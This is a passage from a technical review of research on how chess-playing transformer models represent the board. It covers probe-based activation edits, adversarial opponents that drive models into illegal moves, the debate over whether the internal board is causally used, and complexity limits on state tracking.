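s = (A·P − t) / (V·P)

Each dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the probe's score for "my pawn" is 6 and each unit of scale lowers it by 2, reaching a target of −10 takes a scale of (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. A target of −10 worked well, but setting the scale this way was consistently 1 to 2 points worse than using one fixed scale everywhere.

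Scaling the edit to bring the probe to the same reading in every position worked less well than one might expect, which suggests that the probe's score only roughly matches whatever the later layers respond to. Another possible reason is that the code computes the scale at the last token and then uses it at every earlier one, where the score may have been quite different. Karvonen also tried more elaborate methods, including adjusting the activation step by step until the probe classified the square as empty, as the first Othello experiments had done, but plain subtraction worked better than all of them.

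His experiments only delete pieces, and only those of the player to move. The reported rates are somewhat optimistic because they use the best scales and layers he found. He also reports no comparison with an arbitrary vector of the same size, so his results alone don't show how much of the change is specific to the direction.

### Larger tests on a UCI model

Davis and colleagues make that comparison for their 12-layer UCI model. Two of them first presented the results at a conference in December 2024, and the 2026 article adds more experiments. Their procedure resembles Karvonen's. They find the piece that the model is most likely to move and subtract its vector. The main difference is that they set the length of the edit to a fraction η of the length of the residual stream after normalisation, the rescaling step at the start of each layer's computation. Most tests used an η of 0.5.

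The measure of success is the total probability that the model gives to legal next tokens, so no sampling is needed. Over 498,058 edits, the edited model put an average of 88.8% of its probability on tokens that are legal on the board without the piece. The unedited model put 41.0% on those tokens, almost the same as Karvonen's baseline, despite the different notation. The reason is probably the same too: the model gives its top move about 60% of the probability, and deleting the piece makes that move illegal.

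The control edit added a random vector of the same length. The model's top token stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% after the probe-based edit, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the effect. But this is a weak control, because a random direction in 768 dimensions overlaps very little with any direction the network uses. Subtracting the vector for the same piece on a neighbouring square would be a harder test.

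A second control added the model's own activation from six tokens later in the game. The probability of a legal move fell to 0.550 on the current board and was only 0.620 on the future one. Davis and colleagues conclude that this vector contains too much information and the random one too little. A simpler reason to expect poor results is that the sum mixes White's turn with Black's, since an ordinary UCI move takes two tokens and the other player is therefore to move six tokens later.

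This study has a hundred times as many edits as Karvonen's, but it is worse at ruling out suppression. In the published examples, the next token is the starting square of a move, and a starting square counts as legal if the piece on it can move anywhere. If the edit only lowered the probability of c2, nearly all the remaining probability would be on legal squares. Deleting a piece makes few new starting squares legal, so a calculation like the one that gave 6.6% would have few squares to use. The starting-square token would be the same for a queen's move from d3 to c2 as for any other move by that queen.

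In experiments added in 2026, Davis and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations and built probes from the features they found. The best of these probes identified 88% of squares, compared with 95% for an ordinary linear probe. But when the researchers used the autoencoder probes to make 403,848 edits, the legal probability barely moved from 41%. The change was statistically detectable but too small to be useful. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder, which was trained without information about chess pieces, splits the activations into parts that don't correspond to pieces. A probe that reads the board accurately may therefore fail to edit it, so the ordinary probes' success at editing is a separate finding.

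### How the right scale changes during a game

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested 41 values of η from 0 to 2 over the first 25 moves of 500 games. With a good value, such as 0.3, the edited model put an average of 92% of its probability on legal tokens. They call this average a 92% success rate, but it doesn't measure the share of edits that worked.

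The good range is narrow and shifts as the game gets longer. Its centre at move x is roughly

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This gives 0.56 at x = 1 and 0.30 by x = 5. The first move is an exception because it needs a large edit, and even one that is far too large still works. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream than earlier ones, and that later activations hold finer detail, which a large edit can overwrite. By their formula, the 0.5 used in the bigger study was too high for most of its test positions, which may be why its average was 0.888 instead of 0.92.

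The sensitivity to scale is also evidence against treating these edits as clean deletions. A pawn on a real board is either removed or not, but in the network the same vector can have almost no effect, remove the pawn or spoil the output, depending on its length.

### Adding and moving pieces

Adding a probe vector instead of subtracting it should put a piece on the model's internal board. Davis and Sukthankar only remove pieces in their experiment, though they write that the method can also add them at will. Davis and colleagues give one example that does both. After e2e4 d7d5, White's e4 pawn can capture the black pawn on d5, and the model gives this move 75.8% of the probability. The researchers then add the vectors for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtract those for black pawns on d5 and e7. This is meant to produce the position after e2e4 e7e5, where the e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing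 to capture. After the edit, the model gives almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

The white pawn on e4 loses its moves here because of changes to nearby black pawns, as we would expect if the later layers work out a pawn's moves from the squares in front of it. The edit contains no term for that pawn or any other white piece. In the deletion tests, the experimenters subtract the vector of the piece they expect to stop moving, so it is natural to suspect that they are only suppressing its moves.

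This is only one position, and moves by the d2 pawn are legal on the real board too, so the model predicted nothing that was possible only after the edit. The "black pawn on d5" direction might also be tied to capturing on d5, in which case subtracting it would discourage the capture without any use of the internal board. The edited model also doesn't play quite as if Black had answered with e7e5, since White usually replies to that by moving the knight from g1 to f3, not the d-pawn.

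Repeating this kind of edit over thousands of positions would be a much more direct test than deletion of whether the model uses its internal board. An experimenter could write a black pawn onto a white bishop's diagonal and count how often the model still moves the bishop past it. The count would help show whether blocked-path errors come from losing track of a piece or from misapplying a rule. It would also bear on the conflicting evidence from Balogh and Jelasity, who found that the probe and the move prediction depend on almost unrelated directions in the activations.

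## Adversarial games and the dispute over whether the board is used

The success rates for edited boards are averages over positions from ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity instead search for positions in which a model fails, using an opponent that plays only legal moves and tries to steer the model into an illegal one. They also conclude from tests that the board a probe reads has no causal effect on the moves of most of their models. This seems to contradict the editing experiments, where changing the internal board did change the moves.

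### What soundness requires

Let s be a game record in which every move is legal, W(s) the set of legal next moves and m(s) the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every such s with W(s) ≠ ∅

The condition W(s) ≠ ∅ excludes finished games. The choice m(s) depends on both the network and how the experimenter turns its probabilities into moves. In the main experiments the model always takes its most likely token, so it always gives the same reply to the same record.

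One illegal reply shows that a model is unsound, but legal replies can't prove that it is sound, however many there are. A sound model needs to find only one legal move in each position, not all of them, and it can play badly. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker target because of two theoretical results. Gold's 1967 work implies that a learner can't recover the exact set of valid sequences from samples, even for simple formal languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can eventually produce only valid ones.

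### How White chooses its moves

The attacker plays White and the model plays Black. Each game begins with 10 moves from the model's training data, counting each player's moves separately, and there are 1,000 such openings for each model. After that, White picks its moves by one of five rules:

| Attacker | The legal move that White plays |
|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle (IMO) | The one after which some illegal reply has the highest probability |
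| Board State Oracle (BSO) | The one after which the probe misreads the board most badly |
| Adversarial Detours (AD) | The one the model considers least likely |
| Random Move | Any, chosen at random |
| Sequence Model Move | The one the model considers most likely |

Vafa and colleagues proposed Adversarial Detours in 2024 as a way of leading a model into unfamiliar territory. Balogh and Jelasity designed IMO to look for errors directly. If M(b | sa) is the probability that the model gives to reply b after White adds move a to the record s, IMO plays the move with the highest value of

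f(a) = max M(b | sa), taken over all b that are not in W(sa)

Suppose White has two legal moves. The model's most likely illegal reply has a probability of 2% after the first move and 30% after the second. IMO plays the second move. The model's most likely reply overall may still be legal, in which case IMO repeats the search on the next turn.

BSO tests the probe using the probe's classification loss as its score, which is high when the probe assigns low probability to the true contents of the squares. If the model chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, an attacker that makes the probe misread the board should also make the model play illegal moves.

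### Four ways to train the models

The four training methods use different objectives. Next-token training (NT) is the usual one. The probability distribution objective (PD) trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. After the six moves of the running example, 13 white pieces can move, so each of their squares has a target probability of 1/13. If "f1" comes next, each of the bishop's five destinations has a target of 1/5.

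The resulting targets aren't uniform over complete moves. The bishop's move f1b5 has a target of 1/13 × 1/5 = 1/65, while h1g1, the only legal move of the rook on h1, has a target of 1/13, even though a strong player would hardly ever move that rook here. PD therefore teaches the model to separate illegal moves from bad ones, which next-token training on skilled games can't do. But it doesn't reward good play. A well-trained PD model gives many squares almost the same probability, so tiny differences determine which move it makes.

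The other two objectives, NT+JP and PD+JP, add a joint probe, which predicts the board from the last layer and is trained together with the network. Balogh and Jelasity expected this to make the model represent the board more accurately and therefore play more soundly.

### Every model breaks the rules

None of the 24 models is sound. IMO succeeded in at least 97.2% of games against each of the 12 models trained on random games. For next-token training, the shares of games in which the model broke a rule were:

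| Attacker | Random, 500,000 | Random, 2 million | Random, 10 million | Lichess, 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 38–39% |
| Random Move | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial Detours | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| BSO | 88.6% | 77.9% | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Sequence Model Move | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% | 28.7% |

Some of IMO's success comes from how many positions it searches. The model trained on 10 million random games plays 99.86% legal moves in ordinary test games. Its games against IMO last about 52 moves after the opening, of which 26 are White's. If White has 30 legal moves each time, IMO examines 780 positions per game. If the model's reply to each had an independent 0.14% chance of being illegal, the chance of IMO finding at least one illegal reply would be 1 − 0.9986⁷⁸⁰, or about 66%. A model with a low error rate can therefore fail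 in most games against an opponent that searches for its mistakes, so IMO's high success rate alone doesn't show that the model lacks an internal board.

False endings, where the model outputs the end-of-game marker too early, also count as failures here. For the same model, Balogh and Jelasity's results break down as follows:

| Attacker | All failures | Illegal moves | False endings | Remainder | Average moves after the opening |
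|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 51.5 |
| Random Move | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 106.5 |
| Adversarial Detours | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 96.7 |
| BSO | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 43.9 |
| Sequence Model Move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 46.7 |

More than half of IMO's successes against this model are false endings, whereas illegal moves dominate for most other models. The headline figure of 97.2% is therefore weaker evidence about how this model tracks the board than it seems.

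The remainder, which Balogh and Jelasity don't explain, is large only where the games run long. It probably consists mainly of failures after move 150, the length of the longest training games. The PD model trained on Lichess games fits this explanation. It broke a rule in 91.4% of games against a random opponent, but the illegal moves and false endings in the breakdown account for only 16.7%. Its games lasted 132 moves on average after a 10-move opening, which brings them close to move 150.

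Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden failures beyond this limit as a sign that the models have no abstract board representation independent of game length. The failures could instead come from the way GPT-2 encodes text position. It adds a separate learned vector to the input for each position in the text, and games of 150 moves fill about 300 positions. Training never used the vectors for later positions, so they could disrupt the computation from the first layer onwards, whether or not the model uses a board.

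The same team trained another 24 models with the LLaMA design, which encodes token position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers instead of adding a learned vector. Some of these models, especially those trained with PD, could play legal moves after move 150, but the LLaMA models were generally less sound than the GPT-2 models. IMO succeeded in 65.9% of games against the next-token Lichess version, and most errors came before the limit.

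The results also don't depend much on the models always taking the most likely token. When the models sampled from their four most likely tokens, IMO succeeded in at least 95.8% of games against every random-trained model and in 65.4% against the next-token Lichess model. When the Lichess model took the most likely token, a variant of IMO that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of using only the largest, succeeded in 48.1% of games. The original attack's 38–39% is therefore a lower bound on how often an opponent could make this model fail.

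### Starting from random openings

The next-token Lichess model looks much more robust than the models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that it keeps returning to familiar positions, because it predicts good moves and concentrates its probability on a few of them. It may also have fewer chances to make an illegal move, since its games against a random opponent last only about 50 moves after the opening, presumably because it delivers checkmate.

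To take away the familiar positions, they started games with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, again with 1,000 openings of each length. The model broke the rules much more often:

| Attacker | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random Move | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial Detours | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
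| BSO | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Sequence Model Move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

Letting the model choose White's moves was the only attack that did less damage after 20 or 40 random moves than after a familiar opening. Most of this attack's successes in the familiar games were false endings, and random openings may reduce these by making resignation seem less likely.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model hasn't learned the true rules. But these random openings are both longer and stranger than the familiar ones. *Chess-World-Model* separates the two effects by including random games cut to the lengths of human ones. Scores on human games had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, while scores on the length-matched random games still differed between designs at 43 million. Unfamiliar play can therefore make the board harder to track, even for a network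 whose only task is to track it. An illegal move after a random opening may come from losing track of a piece, so it wouldn't show that the model ignores its board.

Random openings can also change the skill level a model imitates. When Karvonen began games with 20 random moves, his 16-layer model's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skilled. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised the win rate to 43.2%. Apparently the model could still play fairly well in these positions but was predicting the moves of weak players.

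If the same thing happened in Balogh and Jelasity's model, the model would play worse moves, fail to finish off its opponent and reach stranger positions. This wouldn't explain the illegal moves themselves, because weak players on Lichess make only legal ones, but it would give an attacker more opportunities. Running IMO against a model with the skill vector added would show how much of the increase comes from this effect.

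*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports that a model with 270 million parameters consistently makes legal moves in configurations it never saw in training. This result is relevant to whether transformers use an internal board only if the model has to work out the position from the moves, because a model that receives the board as input doesn't need to track it. Unfamiliar positions are also an easier test than an opponent that searches for errors.

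### What kind of rule breaks

Balogh and Jelasity sort the failures into seven types. The examples below suppose that White has played f1b5 in the running example and the model must answer for Black:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent piece | b8a6, although the knight has left b8 |
| Opponent's piece | f3g5, which moves White's knight |
| Immovable piece | c8e6, although Black's own pawns box in the bishop |
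| Invalid direction | f8f6, which moves a bishop straight ahead |
| Erroneous move | d8d6, which takes the queen through the pawn on d7 |
| Structural error | e8q, which isn't a move in UCI at all |
| False ending | The end-of-game marker |

"Erroneous move" is a catch-all that also includes illegal castling, capturing a king and moving next to the enemy king.

Only moving a nonexistent piece or an opponent's piece clearly shows that the model is tracking the board incorrectly. Trying to move a piece that cannot move and making an erroneous move are among the most common failures in every model, but either can come from a wrong board or from a rule the model hasn't learned. The IMO attacker produces more of these ambiguous errors, and more invalid directions, than the other attackers do.

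Most illegal moves by models trained on random games or with PD are king moves, while those by next-token models trained on the larger curated sets are mostly pawn moves. The legality of a king move depends on which squares the enemy attacks, so a model could represent every piece's position correctly and still make an illegal king move. Marosi and Antal's finding that networks learn different replies to check separately makes this more plausible. But the published counts don't compare each illegal move with the model's internal board, so they can't establish how often this happened.

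### The case that the board is a by-product

Balogh and Jelasity begin their argument against a causal role with the weakness of BSO. As intended, the probes are less accurate in BSO's games than in ordinary ones. Yet the models break the rules less often than when White moves at random (54.1% of games versus 67.3% for the largest random set). If the moves depended on the probed board, one would expect the models to break the rules more often against BSO.

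The breakdown of failures considerably weakens this comparison. BSO draws illegal moves from that model in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for random play, and its games are less than half as long. Random play has the higher total because of failures the breakdown doesn't explain, which probably reflect the length limit. BSO also produces more illegal moves than random play against 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, though in one case the difference is a single game.

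BSO's success doesn't establish that misleading the probe causes the errors. Adversarial Detours doesn't use the probe, yet it produces more illegal moves than BSO against all 12 models. BSO may succeed because positions that are hard for the probe are also unusual, which makes them hard for the model. BSO's results therefore give little support to either side of the dispute over whether the model uses the board.

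A more direct test checks whether the illegal moves that BSO gets the model to make would be legal on the board that the probe reads. If so, the model may have acted on the same mistaken board. The paper's caption and main text describe the reported ratio in opposite ways, but the joint-probe results show that it must be the share of these illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board. Joint probes read the true board almost perfectly, so a move that is illegal on the true board should almost never be legal on theirs, and the figure for the Lichess model with a joint probe is only 2.3%.

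On this reading, 19.3% of the illegal moves by the ordinary next-token Lichess model were legal on the probed board. The figure was 14.4% for the largest random set and 38.6% for the smallest, where the probe makes many more mistakes. In most cases, the move was also illegal on the probed board. The remaining cases could be errors shared by the model and the probe, or coincidence. Balogh and Jelasity don't report how often a randomly chosen illegal move becomes legal on the same misread boards, which would distinguish the two explanations.

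With the largest random set, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% of squares to almost exactly 100% but did not improve the model's play, as IMO's success rate went from 97.2% to 97.6%. For the Lichess model, joint training helped a little after familiar openings and more after random ones. With 60 random moves at the start, it lowered IMO's success rate from 86.4% to 79.7% and the random opponent's from 49.5% to 34.3%. The latter drop of 15 points is too big to be sampling error in 1,000 games, although it could be a difference between two training runs. Balogh and Jelasity describe the overall effect of joint training as negligible, which is fair for the other datasets.

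Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the next-token prediction error and the probe error. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the final activation would increase that error fastest. The cosine distance between two directions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 10,000 games per model, the distance between the two gradients was between 0.966 and 1.000, even for networks with joint probes. They infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the representation.

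Finally, they compared three sets of moves: those legal on the true board, those legal on the probed board, and those to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%. They scored the agreement between two sets by dividing the number of moves in both by the number in either. The moves legal on the probed board agreed substantially better with those legal on the true board than the model's moves did. The difference was largest for next-token models with joint probes, where the probed board always agreed with the true one but the model's moves did not.

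Like R-precision, this measure penalises a model for concentrating probability on some legal moves over others. If a position has 36 legal moves and the model gives at least 1% probability to six of them and to no illegal ones, it scores 6/36, or 17%, even though it made no mistake. This probably explains much of the disagreement in models trained on skilled games. Consistent with this, models trained with PD scored higher.

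### Why the edits can still work

All the probes in these tests read the last layer, after which the model only converts the result into token probabilities. If a chess model uses its representation of the board in the middle layers to work out a move, the last layer may still hold both the board and the move, but the output would then depend only on the move.

Suppose a network's final activation contains two numbers, x, which records whether a bishop stands on f1, and y, which is the score for playing f1b5. An earlier layer calculated y from x. The final prediction depends only on y and the probe only on x, so their gradients are at right angles, with a cosine distance of exactly 1, even though the model used the board to choose the move. The distance would be the same if y had been calculated without x, so the gradient test at the last layer can't show whether the model used the board.

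Unrelated directions would also be nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. The similarity for the next-token Lichess model is 1 − 0.966 = 0.034. This is probably more than chance, because random deviations would cancel out in an average over thousands of games, but the overlap is slight. The reported distances fit the claim that the last layer stores the board and the move in different directions, but they don't show how the model arrived at the move.

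The editing results vary by layer in the same way. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time, editing the fifth layer worked best, and editing the last was barely better than making no edit. If he had tested only the last layer, he might also have concluded that the model's internal board had no effect on its moves.

Chawla and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They rotated a model's activations to convert its processing from standard Othello to a variant called Iago. The rotation worked almost equally well throughout the game when applied after any of the first seven layers. When applied after the eighth and last layer, it worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. Their explanation is that later layers can continue computing from a rotated activation, but a rotation after the last layer can't correct what the network has already computed.

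Timing can also explain the joint-probe results. The extra training requires the board to be readable at the last layer, and the network could do this by completing the board in its final layers, too late to affect the move. The board in the middle layers, and whatever the network does with it, could remain much as before. Nanda and colleagues found that moves in Othello sometimes emerge before the finished board. If this also happens in chess, the model might choose some moves without a complete board while using one for others.

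The illegal moves that the probed board would have ruled out are harder to explain away. If the board is accurate at the last layer of a network trained without a joint probe, it was probably accurate a few layers earlier as well. So the right information seems to have been available to the model in at least some of these positions, and it still played an illegal move. The model may not have used the board, or it may have used the correct position but misapplied a rule, especially one about check. The common error types are consistent with the second explanation.

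The two lines of work also measure different things. Edits are judged by their average success. Karvonen had good reason to say that edits to his 16-layer model worked, even though 8% of the moves after an edit were illegal on the edited board. Soundness allows no failures, and IMO is designed to find them. A model that consults an internal board in nearly every ordinary position, but loses a piece or misapplies a rule in a few unusual ones, would pass Karvonen's test and fail Balogh and Jelasity's.

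The two studies used different models, so each finding could in principle be correct for the models tested. But the difference in notation is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, because Davis and colleagues' edits also worked on a UCI model. No one appears to have published such edits on Balogh and Jelasity's models.

This reconciliation is an inference from the separate experiments, and neither study tests it. Balogh and Jelasity present the final-layer results as evidence about causation, but they never change an activation to see how it affects the next move. BSO changes the game, which alters everything the model reads, and the gradients measure only what would change the output at the model's last step. Their results show that a nearly perfect board reading doesn't guarantee legal play, but tests at the last layer can't establish that the board plays no causal role. The edits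 are better evidence on the narrower question of whether changing the internal board can change the moves, because they change that board directly.

### An experiment that could decide

Balogh and Jelasity released their trained networks and last-layer probes in *chess-models*, so the materials for a direct test are public. An experimenter could train new probes on every layer of the next-token Lichess model and then replay the games in which IMO produced an illegal move.

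Suppose the model moves a black bishop from c8 to h3 through a pawn on d7. The experimenter would first probe the middle layers for the contents of d7. If the probe reads the square as empty, the experimenter would add the pawn's vector there and check whether the model stops moving the bishop through it. If it does, the model was using its internal board, and the board was wrong. If the probe already finds the pawn, the model has either failed to apply the rule or chosen its move by some other route. Adding a pawn's vector on the same diagonal in ordinary positions, where the bishop's path is actually clear, would help distinguish these explanations. A model that responds correctly there can use the board to work out a bishop's path, even if it failed to do so in IMO's position.

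Adding the same pawn to a nearby square off the diagonal would serve as a control, since it should not change the bishop's moves. Repeating the edit at each layer would show whether the board loses its influence towards the end of the network, as it did in Karvonen's model.

The gradient test could also be applied to the middle layers, where a change to the activation still passes through the rest of the network before it affects the output. The useful comparison there is between squares that matter for a particular move and squares that don't, rather than with zero. For example, the score for moving the bishop to h3 should be more sensitive to the direction for a pawn on d7 than to the direction for a pawn on a7. As of October 2026, no published reply to Balogh and Jelasity appears to have carried out these tests.

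## How a transformer could compute the board from moves

Experiments with probes and edits test whether the network represents the board, but they don't explain how it computes the board from a list of moves. The network has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, so it must process many moves at once. Working out a position by hand shows what that requires.

### Working out a position by hand

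In UCI notation, a square is empty if the latest move that mentions it started there, and holds the moved piece if that move ended there. A square that no move mentions is unchanged from the start of the game. Captures need no extra rule, because the capturing piece's arrival becomes the latest mention of the square. If each player's turn counts as one move, White makes the odd-numbered moves, so the move's number gives the piece's colour.

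Finding the type of piece takes longer. Suppose the running example continues for five more moves:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 a7a6 b5a4 b7b5 a4b3

The piece on b3 came from a4 on move 11. It had reached a4 from b5 on move 9, and b5 from f1 on move 7. No earlier move includes f1, where White has a bishop at the start, so the piece on b3 is a bishop. At b5, the trace has to find the latest arrival before move 9, when the bishop left. A search that included later moves would find the black pawn that arrived on b5 on move 10.

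In SAN, the same moves are:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 4.Bb5 a6 5.Ba4 b5 6.Bb3

The letter B now shows that the piece is a bishop, but the last move to mention a4 is still the one that put a bishop there, so the reader has to work out which bishop moved. Here the square's colour is enough to tell, because b3 is light and White's other bishop, on c1, can only reach dark squares.

When two knights or two rooks appear able to reach the same square, working out which one moved sometimes depends on a pin. Suppose White has knights on c3 and g1 that could both jump to e2, but a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1. The move is written Ne2 in SAN, with no extra letter to identify the knight, because only the g1 knight can legally make it. A reader who overlooks the pin can't tell which knight moved. Pins are among the properties that linear probes recover least accurately from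 a PGN model, so missed pins could cause some of the model's errors about vacated squares.

Special moves need further rules:

| Move | UCI | SAN | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White castles kingside | e1g1 | O-O | The rook went from h1 to f1. In UCI, also that the piece on e1 was a king, since a rook or queen can make the same move |
| White captures en passant | e5d6 | exd6 | The moving piece was a pawn and d6 was empty, so the captured pawn stood on d5 |
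| A white pawn promotes | e7e8q | e8=Q | The piece is a queen from now on, so a trace of its type has to stop here |

If White castles on the next turn in the example, the simple UCI rule gets two squares wrong. It keeps a rook on h1, because no move has included that square, and it keeps f1 empty, because the last move that included f1 was the bishop leaving it.

### Tracing every piece in a few layers

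A transformer can process all the moves in parallel. At each UCI move, an attention layer could find the most recent arrival on the square the piece is leaving and copy information from it. Tracing back one move per layer would take too many layers for a rook that has moved thirty times, but the network could double the number of moves traced back with each layer.

In the example, one layer could link move 11 to move 9, and move 9 to move 7. The next layer could then use the link stored at move 9 to connect move 11 to move 7, which started from f1. The next two layers would reach four and eight of the piece's moves back. In general, k layers reach 2^(k−1) moves back, so six layers reach 32 and twelve reach 2,048.

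Once the network has identified the piece behind each move, it could get the current board by addition. Suppose that the activation at each move records the change the move made, so that f1b5 takes a bishop off f1 and puts one on b5. The bishop's three moves then add up as follows:

(−f1 + b5) + (−b5 + a4) + (−a4 + b3) = −f1 + b3

The squares in between cancel out, leaving one bishop missing from f1 and one added on b3. A capture needs another term to remove the captured piece, so the network has to identify that piece too. Attention can collect these records from every move in a single layer, but it averages them instead of adding them. This divides every entry by the number of moves, so later steps would have to scale the result back up. A linear probe could read a board built this way because the board is a weighted sum.

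This is one design that would work, inferred from what attention can do rather than observed in a chess model. The depth at which the board appears doesn't help much in testing it. Karvonen's probes are most accurate at layer 6 of 8 in one network and layer 12 of 16 in the other, so computing the board doesn't seem to take a fixed number of layers.

A network may also use shortcuts. Only a knight can make a move shaped like g1f3, so the two squares identify the piece without tracing its earlier moves. Only a bishop or a queen can move four squares along a diagonal, as in f1b5. A network could identify most pieces by combining clues from their last few moves, without going back to the start of the game. It would make mistakes mainly with pieces that have made only short moves, such as a queen that has moved one square at a time.

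### Chess as a shuffling problem

The doubling method needs more layers as games get longer, though the number grows slowly. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a strong reason to think that no method can track UCI games of every length with a fixed number of layers.

Tracking a chess board is a case of state tracking, where a text lists changes to a small world and the task is to find its final state. A light switch is easy to track because the order of the flips doesn't matter, only whether their number is odd or even. Shuffling is harder because order matters. If five balls lie in five numbered places and someone swaps the balls in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5, the ball that began in place 5 ends up in place 3. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in place 1.

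Complexity theory makes this difference precise by measuring how deep a circuit must be to solve a problem. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. These circuits can get wider for longer inputs, within limits, and they can count because they include gates that switch on when at least k of their inputs are on. A larger class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of layers.

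Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a realistic limit on numerical precision can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is NC¹-complete, which means that every other problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. So no such transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements unless TC⁰ contains all of NC¹. Most researchers believe that it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

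To extend this to chess, Merrill and colleagues turn shuffles into chess moves. Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Six black moves exchange the pieces on a8 and c8:

a8a7 c8c6 a7c7 c6a6 c7c8 a6a8

White has to move in between, so the white king steps back and forth between a1 and b1, ending where it began. The swap takes 12 moves in total. Similar sequences swap the other pairs, and any rearrangement of five pieces is a series of swaps. Someone with a perfect chess tracker could therefore solve the shuffling problem by replacing each rearrangement with its fixed list of moves and checking whether the rook is back on a8.

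The proof depends on the notation. Rooks and queens both move in straight lines, so the same UCI text is legal wherever the rook is and can't be used to locate it. In SAN, every rook move would start with R, and the latest one would show where the rook is. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier. Their proof therefore applies to models like Toshniwal and colleagues', which read UCI, but not to Karvonen's, which read PGN.

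### Why real games escape the limit

The theorem concerns games of any length, but a deep enough network could always compute the board for games below a fixed maximum length. The chess problem in the proof also ignores draws, as the researchers acknowledge. The exchanges contain no captures or pawn moves, and under the current rules a game ends automatically after 75 moves by each player without either. That limit is 150 moves in total, or twelve and a half exchanges. The same rule makes every game of chess finite, since a game can have only so many captures and pawn moves.

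The doubling method could also easily handle twelve exchanges. The rook makes three moves in the exchange above, so it would make 36 in twelve exchanges, and seven layers could trace it back to the start. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a 12-layer network to lose track of the board in a game of ordinary length. The failures that Balogh and Jelasity found beyond move 150 don't confirm the theorem either, because unfamiliar position vectors could also cause them.

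To test what networks learn, rather than what they could compute, Merrill and colleagues trained them on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. The hardest was to track five objects through rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which is still an NC¹-complete problem. Another task also depended on order but has a fixed-depth solution in theory. The easiest was addition modulo 60.

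A simple recurrent network, which updates a memory after each item, learned all three tasks with one layer, regardless of sequence length. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on both tasks where order matters, including the one with a fixed-depth solution. The researchers suggest that transformers may be unable to express that solution, or that it may be hard for them to learn. In chess, a transformer could therefore fail to track a long game even when a suitable method exists. A recurrent network that could track the game in principle may also fail to learn how. In the 2021 chess experiments, the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made more illegal moves than GPT-2 at every training set size.

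### Looking for the method inside trained networks

Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, notes that earlier work found linear board representations without explaining how they arise. The paper studies a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess games in PGN and proposes an algorithm by which it computes the board. The abstract doesn't give the algorithm's steps or the evidence for it, so it doesn't establish which method the model uses.

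A convincing account of a PGN model would have to explain how it clears the squares that pieces leave, since SAN doesn't name most of them. It would also have to identify the attention heads (the separate searches that run side by side within an attention layer) that do this. Disabling those heads should cause specific errors. For example, if one head finds the square that a knight left, removing it should make a probe report the knight on both its old square and its new one.

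The Othello networks offer some clues to the parts such an algorithm might use. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports both kinds. In an eight-layer model, heads in the early layers attended to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attended mostly to the most recent ones. Heads that follow only one player's moves would suit the adding-up method, because they could total each player's changes separately and label the results "mine" and "yours".

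Nanda and colleagues also found that the network records which discs each move flips. A linear probe's score for flipped discs rose from about 75% at the first layer they tested to 97% at the sixth. The flips are the difference between one board and the next, and the researchers point out that a program could keep a board up to date by applying these differences one after another. A transformer can't do this over a whole game, but it might combine many recorded changes at once. The researchers treat the flipped-disc signal only as a hint about how the rest of the computation works.

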